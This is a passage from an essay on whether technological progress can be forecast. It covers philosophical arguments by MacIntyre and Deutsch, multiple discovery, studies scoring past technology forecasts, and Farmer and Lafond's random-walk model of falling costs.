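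The first answer defends the argument by narrowing it. Even the wheel may not meet MacIntyre's test, since someone who had moved a heavy stone on rolling logs and had seen a stick turning in a hole already had most of the parts. If people build nearly all inventions by combining familiar things, the argument covers very few of them.

Inventions that combine existing things are still hard to foresee. A society with 1,000 basic devices and materials has 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible sets of three. A forecaster could describe any of these without a new concept and still have no idea which would be useful. This is a practical difficulty, which a forecaster can reduce by learning more about materials, costs and what people want. Learning more would not help if predicting inventions were incoherent.

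MacIntyre's second premise is also weaker for machines than for ideas. Anyone who can state a new theory in full already has it, but people can describe a machine long before anyone can make it work. In the 1920s the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for patents on an amplifier that used an electric field to control the current through a solid. Shockley was pursuing the same principle at Bell Labs twenty years later, and engineers there did not make a practical version until about 1960. Anyone who had read the patents could have predicted that somebody would build such an amplifier without knowing how to make one work.

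### Describing the job instead of the machine

MacIntyre's first premise fails more often than his second. People can predict that some device will do a particular job by a particular time without specifying the device or its design. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set.

The writer Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites much more exactly. In a letter to the magazine *Wireless World* in February 1945, he suggested that a satellite at the right distance from the Earth would circle it once every 24 hours and so stay above the same place. In October he published a longer article proposing three such stations to relay radio and television around the world. He could calculate the orbit from Newton's laws, and the German V-2 had recently shown how powerful rockets could be.

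Clarke correctly forecast the satellites' function and orbit, but his design was wrong and his date was about thirty years too late. He imagined space stations with living quarters for a crew, regularly supplied by rocket. In his letter he described the idea as "perhaps half a century ahead", but Syncom 3, an unmanned American satellite, reached the kind of orbit he had described in 1964. MacIntyre could not dismiss Clarke's forecast as foretelling, because Clarke had excellent grounds for it. He could only say that a relay in orbit was not a radically new concept.

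One can also predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution. MacIntyre used a separate argument, from mathematics, against such predictions. He imagined a computer program that could pick out some of a field's unproved statements that mathematicians will prove within ten years. He argued that the program would need a mechanical procedure for telling provable statements from the rest, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough for arithmetic. MacIntyre concluded that the future of mathematics is logically unpredictable.

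This argument does not work. Church's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement, but MacIntyre's program needs to pick out only some statements. A forecaster also does not need to be right every time. A mathematician can give a conjecture a 70 per cent chance of being proved within ten years, because partial results have been coming quickly, without proving the conjecture or contradicting Church's theorem.

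MacIntyre's own example, the proof by Alan Turing that underlies much of computing, supports the same conclusion. MacIntyre thought that nobody could rationally have predicted the proof. But David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked in 1928 for a mechanical procedure that decides whether any given logical statement is provable. After that, one could reasonably expect somebody to settle the question before long. Church and Turing independently did so in 1936 by showing that no such procedure exists.

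A forecaster in 1928 could have predicted that the problem would be answered, but might well have predicted the wrong answer, since Hilbert himself hoped for a procedure. It would have been far harder to predict that Turing would settle the matter by imagining a universal machine, able to carry out the work of any other computing machine. Nothing in the statement of the problem called for such a machine, but it became a foundation of computer science and had greater consequences for technology than the answer itself.

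### Deutsch on prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and an admirer of Popper, made a more demanding version of the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). According to *Times Higher Education*, he distinguishes prediction, which draws rationally on present knowledge, from prophecy, which goes wrong because the prophet cannot imagine what people will later learn. An astronomer can predict the date of an eclipse, but someone who announces what energy people will use in 2150 is prophesying, because people may find new sources before then.

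Deutsch argues that no good explanation can yield even "the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect the result. People in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet, he says, so they could not have assigned either a probability, even a low one. Deutsch also opposes Bayesianism, which Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, describes as the doctrine that rational people always represent their beliefs as probabilities.

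This version of the argument is the most serious for forecasters because it challenges Nielsen's idea that predictability comes in degrees. If Deutsch is right, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of a fusion plant by 2050 has no better grounds than one who gives a 10% chance.

He is right that nobody can list inventions they have not conceived. But a list can include "something nobody has thought of", and past experience gives some guide to how likely that entry is. An oil company in 1900 that could not have named nuclear power could still have asked how often a new source of energy had taken over from an old one in the previous two centuries. The resulting estimate would have been crude, and Knight would have said that the cases were too unlike one another for much confidence. A crude estimate can still beat a baseline, and scoring forecasts can show whether it does.

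MacIntyre himself accepted that scholars can explain how often discoveries occur in particular periods, even when they cannot predict individual discoveries. Engineers have also projected performance trends, such as Moore's law, without knowing which inventions would sustain them. If Deutsch's rule holds without exception, such forecasts should have been no better than guesses.

Deutsch's distinction works better as a warning about explanations that leave out new knowledge. It is also compatible with many claims about what physics allows. Deutsch holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, if they acquire the right knowledge. Someone who accepts this can say a lot about which technologies are possible without predicting when they will arrive.

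### Several inventors at once

Several people often make the same invention at about the same time, which would be surprising if inventions were unforeseeable strokes of genius. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the theory of natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that inventions depend on existing knowledge and devices as well as on ability. They suggested that somebody is bound to build a steamboat once a society has boats and steam engines.

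In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further. He argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have only one author because the others stopped work when they saw the result in print. Scientists hurry to publish because they expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon. That expectation is a forecast, even if they rarely write it down.

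Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, and the historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed in 1963 that chance alone could produce much the same pattern. Imagine 1,000 discoveries ready for someone to make, and 1,000 successful searches that each land on one of them at random. The expected share of discoveries with exactly *k* finders is then about

1 ÷ (*e* × *k*!)

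where *e* is about 2.718.

| Independent discoverers | Merton and Barber's cases | Expected by chance among 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | unknown | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | about 1 |

The model fits the numbers of pairs, triples and quadruples well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how many discoveries were available and Price could choose the figure of 1,000. There are also more cases with six or more discoverers than the model predicts, which suggests that some discoveries were much easier to reach than others. But if the model is even roughly right, more than a third of the discoveries that were ready at a given time were not made. Multiple discovery can therefore be common even if many discoveries are far from inevitable.

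In the same model, a forecaster could predict quite accurately how many discoveries people would make but would have no idea which ones. Insurers can similarly estimate the number of fires without knowing which buildings will burn.

An invention can be inevitable without being predictable. It is inevitable, in Ogburn and Thomas's sense, if somebody would have made it in those conditions whichever individuals were working. It is predictable if someone had enough evidence to expect it before it came. Around 1611, at least four European astronomers independently observed sunspots with telescopes. Once many people owned telescopes, somebody was almost certain to see spots on the Sun, but an astronomer in 1600, with no telescope and no idea that one was coming, had little reason to expect the discovery.

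An invention can also be predictable without being inevitable. Groves accurately predicted the date of the atomic bomb, but the bomb depended on the American government's decision to pay for an enormous wartime project.

Simultaneous invention is better evidence that some inventions were foreseeable shortly before they came. When two people reached the same result within a year or two, the necessary parts had usually become available only recently, and an observer who knew those parts and who was working on them could have expected the result. This implies that well-informed specialists could predict such inventions a few years ahead. It is no evidence that anyone could have foreseen them a century earlier, when most of the parts were missing.

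### Inventions that nobody has conceived

What remains of Popper's argument applies to an invention only until someone has had the ideas it depends on. Premise 2 was true of radio in 1800, when nobody could have given a reasoned forecast of it because nobody had the idea of an electromagnetic wave. James Clerk Maxwell worked out the theory of such waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in the late 1880s. Premise 2 was no longer true of radio by 1892, when the chemist William Crookes described in a magazine how people might use these waves to send telegraph messages without wires, a few years before Guglielmo Marconi did so.

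The argument therefore supports the historical objection only for inventions that nobody has yet conceived. It applies to those inventions in every age, including the Old Stone Age, and would apply to a superintelligence trying to foresee its own later ideas. Because this limit on prediction always exists, it cannot mark a particular moment in history. However, how soon it affects forecasts can change. Nearly a century passed between 1800 and the first radio signals, so a forecaster in 1800 looking ten years ahead did not need to imagine radio. If new ideas took only months to transform an industry, being unable to imagine them would ruin a forecast for the following year.

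## How accurate past technology forecasts were

Popper's argument does not cover technologies that somebody has already thought of. Most technology forecasts are about those, so their accuracy is an empirical question. The best-known evidence is a few embarrassing mistakes by great scientists and inventors. Better evidence comes from researchers who have collected hundreds of old forecasts and scored them.

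### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that important technologies very often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to them. He and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), rely on the same three cases: Wilbur Wright on flight, Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy and Enrico Fermi on the nuclear chain reaction. Ord concludes that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we have reason to doubt the technology but should not bet our lives on the scientists being right. In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Aird re-examined the cases, partly using Ord's footnotes, and found each less clear-cut than short accounts suggest.

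The only evidence for Wright's forecast is his own account in a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, where he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers flew in December 1903. Aird points out that Wright may have made the story up because it flattered him, may have misremembered, or may have been venting frustration. The last is easy to believe, because in the summer of 1901 the brothers' new glider had produced far less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of many small wings, and designed a much better glider for 1902. If Wright meant what he said, he held the view privately and probably for a few months. The episode shows how fast an insider's estimate can change, but it is little help in judging whether to trust the considered forecasts that experts publish.

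Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". In Ord's telling, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the chain reaction the next morning. But Rutherford was talking about firing particles such as protons at atoms, and he was right about that method, which uses more energy than it releases because most of the particles miss. Szilard thought of a different process, in which each splitting atom would release neutrons that split further atoms. He did not know of any element that would behave like this, and chemists in Berlin did not discover the fission of uranium until December 1938. Ord notes in a footnote that people still dispute exactly when Szilard had the idea and how much of the problem he had solved.

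Szilard also had the idea partly because Rutherford's confidence annoyed him. Aird first thought this made the mistake less surprising, since the forecast helped prompt the idea that proved it wrong. A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* replied that it makes matters worse, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire a major discovery. Aird accepted that this was a fair point. Ord also mentions that Rutherford may have seen the potential for a weapon and deliberately put people off. If so, his statement is poor evidence of what experts believed, though it still misled anyone who relied on it.

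In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility". When someone asked him to be more precise, he said "ten percent". Isidor Rabi, another physicist in the room, objected that a 10 per cent chance is not remote if it means that we may die of it. In December 1942 Fermi directed the first such reaction. How wrong his forecast was depends on what he meant by "remote possibility". Yudkowsky reports the 10 per cent figure as 90 per cent confidence that a chain reaction was impossible.

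Aird suggests that Fermi may have been well calibrated, but finding out would require many more of his forecasts. Some of Aird's readers were unimpressed by this defence. One argued that, whatever the number, less than four years before Fermi produced a chain reaction he thought it was probably impossible, so he must have lacked most of the information that would have settled the question. That is true, and physicists in New York and Paris obtained much of that information within months, when they measured the neutrons that fission releases. Before those measurements, 10 per cent may have been a reasonable estimate, but anyone who heard only "remote possibility" would still have got the wrong idea.

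A larger problem is how these cases came to be famous. Suppose that ten physicists each make one forecast like Fermi's, that all ten are well calibrated, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one of the unlikely things happens is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so a writer who looks through all ten has a good chance of finding a forecast that seems foolish. Aird makes a similar point about the whole set. If experts had made 10,000 forecasts about technology and 99 per cent were right, 100 failures would remain for writers to choose from. Finding four bad ones, as Yudkowsky did by counting nuclear engineering in general as a separate case, is therefore almost as likely if experts are nearly always right as if they are nearly always wrong.

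Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, replied in the comments that even hand-picked cases are informative if the pool is small. If history contains about 100 important technologies, and aircraft and atomic bombs both took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2 per cent of important technologies do. This reasoning is sensible and supports Ord's advice, because a 2 per cent risk is too high to ignore when the stakes are extreme. To support Yudkowsky's "very often", one would need to know what happened with the other 98.

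### Less than half came true

In one of the earliest attempts to score a large collection of forecasts, the historian George Wise compared predictions Americans made between 1890 and 1940 with what happened (*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, 1976). Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise helped a little at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. People also predicted the effects of technologies significantly less well than the technologies themselves, which fits the early forecasts about the transistor.

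More surprisingly, Wise found that predictions of continuity did not come true significantly more or less often than predictions of change. "No change" is the most obvious baseline for a forecast, and in many fields it is hard to beat. The comparison is rough because the two groups of predictions were about different things, but it does not support the idea that the people who expected new technology were wrong and the sceptics were right.

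The most famous list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. They listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight technologists and futurists to judge the forecasts. They thought fewer than half were good and timely. They judged about 80 per cent correct in computing and communication, but no more than 50 per cent in any other field. Albright suggested that forecasts in computing and communication did better because the falling cost and rising power of computers were already steady trends by 1967.

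*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how judges scored 100 forecasts. Each judge marked each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant "not yet". About 45 of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average mark was 2 or lower. The four best included the pervasive use of computers in business and television broadcasts straight from satellites to homes. The four worst included human hibernation, for hours or for years, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

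Averages like these can mislead. A forecast passes if four judges give it a 1 and the other four a 3, even though half the panel thinks it has not come true. If seven judges give it a 2 and one gives it a 3, it fails, although all but one think it has come true. The figure of 45 per cent is therefore approximate, and would have been different with another cut-off. But the gap between computing and everything else is too wide to be explained by the choice of cut-off.

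Unlike most forecasters of the time, Kahn and Wiener also said roughly how confident they were. They wrote that some responsible person would argue that each item was very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. They added a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given each item on the main list a probability above 83 per cent. If so, they expected at least 83 of those items to come true, and only about 45 did, which is severe overconfidence. In their defence, they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

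Forecasters can be overconfident and still know something about the future. If experts in 1967 had given the average item on the list a 20 per cent chance, picking a list with 45 hits would have been remarkable. If they had thought most of the items obvious, 45 hits would have been dismal. As Muehlhauser notes, nobody asked such experts at the time, so there is no baseline for judging the result.

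### How much error to allow

The largest scoring projects began as work for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a standard to compare new forecasting methods against. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy later renamed Bryce Space and Technology, started with 310 forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting *whether* something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting *when*.

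The analysts counted a forecast as correct if its error was no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000 was correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, compared with only 14 per cent of longer ones.

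In 2012 the same group extended the work to 1,055 forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), six of the eight forecasting methods now did significantly better than a random guess, and short-range forecasts again did best. The analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate. They also managed to check only about half of the 2,092 forecasts that were clear enough to test. If the rest were mostly about technologies that failed and left no records, the true hit rates were lower.

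Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on technology and other subjects, including economics, population and energy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used the same 30 per cent rule to check 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. About 35 per cent of all the forecasts were hits, and 37 per cent of those about technology. This time, how far ahead a forecast looked seemed to make no difference. The hit rate was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that.

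It would be a mistake to conclude that people can see 25 years ahead as clearly as ten. Under the 30 per cent rule, the number of years that count as a hit for a forecast *t* years ahead is

1 + 2 × 0.3 × *t*

so the target gets wider as it gets further away. Mullins also worked out how often a random guess would hit it, assuming that the event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period.

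| Years ahead | Years that count as a hit | Chance of a hit by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | 12% |
| 15 | 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 13 | 22% |
| 25 | 16 | 27% |
| 30 | 19 | 32% |

A ten-year forecast counts as successful if it is right to within three years, whereas a 25-year forecast can be off by seven and a half years and still count. The ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as guesses would have. The forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded only slightly more often than guesses at 25 or 30 years. Compared with guessing, forecasting skill therefore fell as the horizon lengthened, even though the success rate did not change.

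By the same reasoning, the earlier result looks worse, because the hit rate in the study by Fye and colleagues dropped from 38 to 14 per cent even though the margin allowed for a hit was widening. It is hard to say why forecasts more than ten years ahead were right 14 per cent of the time in that study and about 35 per cent of the time in the later one. The choice of documents might explain the difference. Open Philanthropy picked its documents partly for their analytical rigour, while the earlier project took forecasts from a wide range of public sources. Two reports by NASA, the American space agency, supplied 34 of the 152 hits in the later study, and NASA has an advantage in forecasting spacecraft because it plans and pays for them. The subject matter does not explain the difference, because the technology forecasts in the later study did as well as the rest.

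### Did every method beat a guess?

Mullins reports that all seven forecasting methods did better than an uninformed guess, which hits 21 per cent of the time when averaged over intervals from one to 36 years, but the statistical test does not show this. Mullins counted a method as better than guessing unless the data gave good evidence that it was worse. A method with hardly any data would nearly always pass this test, and one method passed with a single hit in eight forecasts.

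The table shows results for the five methods with enough forecasts to compare, after Mullins removed a few forecasts with extreme errors. The last column is the share of forecast events that had happened by the time of the study, whether or not they happened near the forecast date.

| Method | Forecasts | Hits | Happened at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extending numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
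| Describing trends in words | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Mathematical models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% |

The first four methods scored above the 21 per cent expected from guessing, by margins that are unlikely to be luck. Experts scored below it, though not by enough to rule out bad luck. When experts correctly forecast an event, their date was off by ten years on average, compared with about five years for numerical trends and models.

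The last column also conflicts with the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Their 33 per cent is by far the worst result. Nearly all of these expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at RAND, an American research organisation. The forecasts were often vague, and some described things that seemed to exist already. One was that soldiers would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, though American troops had carried the bazooka since 1942. The table therefore reflects differences between a few documents as much as between methods, and it doesn't show whether experts in general forecast badly.

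The figure for guessing is questionable, and Muehlhauser did not find it convincing. Mullins averaged over intervals that include one to nine years, which the study left out. Averaging only from ten to 36 years raises the chance of a lucky hit to about 25 per cent, and compared with that, the result for games and scenarios no longer looks like clear evidence of skill. But the calculation also assumes that every event happens within the 59 years, and barely more than half of them did. Someone who assigned random dates to the same events would therefore have scored well below 25 per cent. Even with these faults corrected, random guessing remains a weak test of skill. A better test would have compared the forecasts with a straight-line extension of the latest available trend, but nobody ran it.

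### Why military forecasts scored 76 per cent

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found much higher accuracy. They collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, the findings of an army project and a thriller by an intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists each scored only the statements on subjects they knew, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76.

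That is more than five times the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts. Most of the difference probably arises because Kott and Perconti scored whether a technology would exist by a certain time, while the other studies scored when it would arrive. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as arrived if, by 2020, anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, was selling it or was using it even experimentally, however early this happened. If a 1996 forecast predicted a technology for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, they would have given the forecast full marks. Under the 30 per cent rule it would be a miss, because the technology came almost eight years before the earliest acceptable date.

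Two smaller studies that Kott and Perconti describe fit this pattern. In 1981 a group of experts predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would occur within 30 years and that the other nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72 per cent. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in twenty, so this is moderate evidence of skill. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, has reported typical errors of between one year early and three years late on forecasts ten years ahead. Its own experts seem to have decided when each technology had arrived, which makes the result less impressive.

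Other rules in the military study could have helped or hurt the forecasters. The study left out vague statements and removed the qualifications from the rest, so that "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". That could work against the forecasters. But the assessors also had to guess what brief and loosely worded statements meant, and a sympathetic reading would help the forecasters. Some of the forecasts also contradict each other. One forecaster expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, while two others expected aircraft to carry lasers that could shoot down other aircraft. They disagreed similarly about electromagnetic guns. At most one side of each dispute can be right, which partly explains why forecasts about weapons fired directly at a visible target scored only 0.50.

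Here too, scores differed widely between fields. Statements about sensing, communication, computing and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it resembles the one Albright found in Kahn and Wiener's list. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but could not explain why from their data. Three groups of researchers, using different forecasts and scoring rules, therefore agree that people have forecast information technology better than other technologies, which makes this the most dependable result in this literature.

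### Muehlhauser's doubts about the whole exercise

Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the Mullins study and read most of the others, came to think that these studies teach us little. His reasons include the vague wording and missing baselines already discussed, and that forecasters hardly ever gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Words such as "likely" do not help much, since people use them for very different probabilities.

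Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 and over in the United States in 2000 at about 232 million. Mullins's team found two sources for the true number, but their figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Checking a population forecast for a rich country thus required some guesswork, and the number of people using a technology is usually harder to establish.

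Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters were trying very hard. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them, and forecasters who don't expect to be checked have little reason to be careful. Forecasters also rarely answered the same questions, so when one method did better, it's impossible to tell whether the method was better or its questions were easier. Testing this properly would mean assigning methods to forecasters at random and then waiting ten years or more for the results.

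Tetlock came closest to meeting these standards, but his questions were about politics and economics. He asked experts to give probabilities for events from one to 25 years ahead. When he published in 2005, hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years. Accuracy declined towards chance over that period, though Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than summaries of Tetlock's work had led him to expect. It is unclear how far this applies to technology, which is constrained by physical laws and may be less exposed to chance events such as the scandals that can decide elections.

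These criticisms are strong reasons not to quote a precise accuracy for technology forecasts. They weaken rough comparisons within a single study less, because the same judges applied the same rule to every forecast. Vague wording and lenient marking could raise or lower all the scores together, but they would not so easily put computing ahead each time unless forecasts about computers were also easier to mark as correct. They may have been, because a computer's speed and price are easy to measure. But computing still came out ahead in the military study, which asked only whether a working system existed.

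### Grading individual futurists

In 2014, many journalists looked back at the predictions that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had made 50 years earlier and called them astonishingly accurate. Kott and Perconti point out that none of these journalists measured how accurate he had been. Two assessments published in 2022 graded well-known futurists more carefully, and they reached opposite conclusions.

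Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to find and score predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three leading science-fiction writers of their generation. In his article *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he judged Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's middling and Heinlein's poor. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts a later section covers. Luu found that every one he examined had a poor record. He had to pick successful forecasters from memory, which he admitted could bias the comparison. The successful forecasters tended to know a great deal about the particular technology they were writing about.

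Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they graded different people. Neither group is a fair sample of futurists. One was three writers famous for their stories, and the other was people famous for bold predictions, which attract attention but are less likely to come true. Grades also depend on how the grader reads loosely worded predictions. A generous reader would count "Computers will transform education" as correct, a reader who expected schools to look different would count it as wrong, and Mullins would exclude it because it has no date. Karnofsky's "fine" was also a modest standard. He wanted to know whether trying to foresee the distant future is hopeless, and one good record is enough to show that it isn't. Luu wanted to know which futurists to believe, and one good record among several bad ones doesn't help much with that.

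### The inventions missing from the lists

All these scores measure how many forecasts came true, but not how many of the important inventions that appeared had been forecast. Suppose that a forecaster in 1960 named ten inventions and eight of them appeared by 2000, for a score of 80 per cent. If 100 equally important inventions appeared in those years, including those eight, the forecaster missed 92, but these omissions would not lower the score in any study described here. Kott and Perconti consider the failure to count missed inventions perhaps the most serious limitation of their own work. They regard failing to foresee a weapon as just as serious a mistake as forecasting one that never appears, because an enemy who has the unforeseen weapon could inflict a disaster on a country.

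Nobody has measured well how often forecasters missed important inventions, and it is difficult to see how one would do it. Somebody would have to decide which inventions mattered, then search everything written beforehand for each of them. The discussion under *Futurism's Track Record*, a post about old predictions, shows how this can go wrong. One reader complained that futurists had failed to foresee home computers and the web. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers and something like a search engine in a 1946 story. A third objected that magazines published so many stories, on so many subjects, that one can find a match for almost any invention. Because Leinster had the idea early, the last section's argument about unconceived inventions does not apply to the web after 1946, but his story does not show that a reader at the time could have picked it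 out from the others.

The post gives its writer's impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists judged what was technically possible much better than educated people in general, who nearly always underestimated it. But the futurists were often too optimistic about dates, and were no better than anyone else at predicting social consequences or which working inventions would sell. The larger studies support the point about social consequences but not the one about optimism. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecast dates were about as likely to be too late as too early.

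Premise 2 of the historical objection, that nobody could ever predict coming technology, is therefore false as it stands. People who extended numerical trends were right about half the time, on a test where a random guess would have been right about a quarter of the time at most. The army scientists found that most of the technologies forecast in the 1990s existed by about 2020. The premise is much closer to true for the date of an invention decades away, or for how people will use it. Nobody has properly tested it for inventions that were not on any forecast list. The premise is least true of computing, and most people who expect a singularity expect it to come from computers, so the average record for all technology may make a singularity look harder to foresee than it is.

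## Which parts of technological progress follow predictable trends

Extending a numerical trend was the most accurate of the methods Mullins compared, but forecasters also need to know how far the outcome may differ from the trend. Researchers at Oxford have measured this for the costs of dozens of products, from transistors to beer. Their method estimates the likely size of a forecast's error in advance.

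### Two laws of falling cost

Researchers use the name "Moore's law" for more than the growth in transistor numbers. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year:

cost in year *t* = starting cost × e^(μ*t*)

The number μ (mu) is called the drift, and it is negative when the cost is falling. With a drift of −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5 per cent a year and halves in about seven years. With a drift of −0.50, roughly the transistor's, it falls by 39 per cent a year and halves in less than 17 months.

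Some technologies do not get cheaper. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of electricity. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive after the first commercial plant opened in 1956, and for decades experts' forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three. Solar panels, by contrast, cost less than 1/2,000 as much in 2013 as in 1956.

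Wright's law takes its name from Theodore Wright, who published a study of the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. It relates cost to experience instead of time. Each time cumulative production doubles, meaning the total number of units ever made, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^ω

For solar modules, ω (omega) is about −0.38, so doubling the total produced multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or about 0.77, a fall of 23 per cent. If everybody stopped making solar modules for ten years, a forecaster using Moore's law would still expect them to get cheaper, but one using Wright's law would not.

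### A random walk with a slope

The usual way to apply Moore's law is to draw the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs and extend it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage of silicon makes solar modules dear one year, the forecaster expects the price to be back on the line the next. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that shocks last, and that each year's change starts from wherever the price has got to:

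*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, and *n* is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. For solar modules μ is −0.10 and *K* is 0.15, so in about two years out of three the change in price is between a fall of 22 per cent and a rise of 5 per cent.

To make a forecast, one first estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes in *y*. The costs in between cancel out, so the answer depends only on the first and last:

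estimated μ = (*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *m*)) ÷ *m*

One then adds this amount to the latest *y* for each of the τ (tau) years ahead. The forecast can go wrong because of what happens later and because of what happened before. Future shocks add up, and after τ years their total has a variance of τ*K*². Past shocks have also pushed the estimated drift away from the true one, by an amount with a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats that mistake in every future year, which multiplies it by τ and its variance by τ². The expected squared error, in units of *K*², is

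(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ inside the brackets is the accumulated effect of future shocks, and would remain even with an endless record of past costs. The τ²/*m* is the effect of misjudging the drift. It is much smaller than τ when the forecast is much shorter than the record, and equal to τ when the two are the same length. The fraction in front is there because the forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few changes. It equals 2 when *m* is 5 and about 1.12 when *m* is 20.

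The formula has the same form for every technology, so dividing each error by the technology's own *K* should make the errors for beer and transistors follow the same pattern, which allows them to be pooled. The test depended on pooling because many of the records were only 15 or 20 years long, too short to show much by themselves.

### Testing the formula on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date, using only the data available then, and checked against what followed. Their data covered 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy equipment, household goods and foods. They based each forecast on six years of costs (so *m* was 5) and forecast up to 20 years ahead from every year the data allowed, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

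The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because the shocks are not independent and good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a correlation between the shocks of neighbouring years, with the same strength for every technology. The size and spread of the errors then agreed well with the theory at nearly all horizons.

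But they had chosen the strength of the correlation to fit these same errors. When they measured the correlation in each technology and averaged the results, it was much weaker, and the model with that value failed their tests. Some of the extra error may therefore have another cause, such as changes in the drift. They also found some evidence that progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

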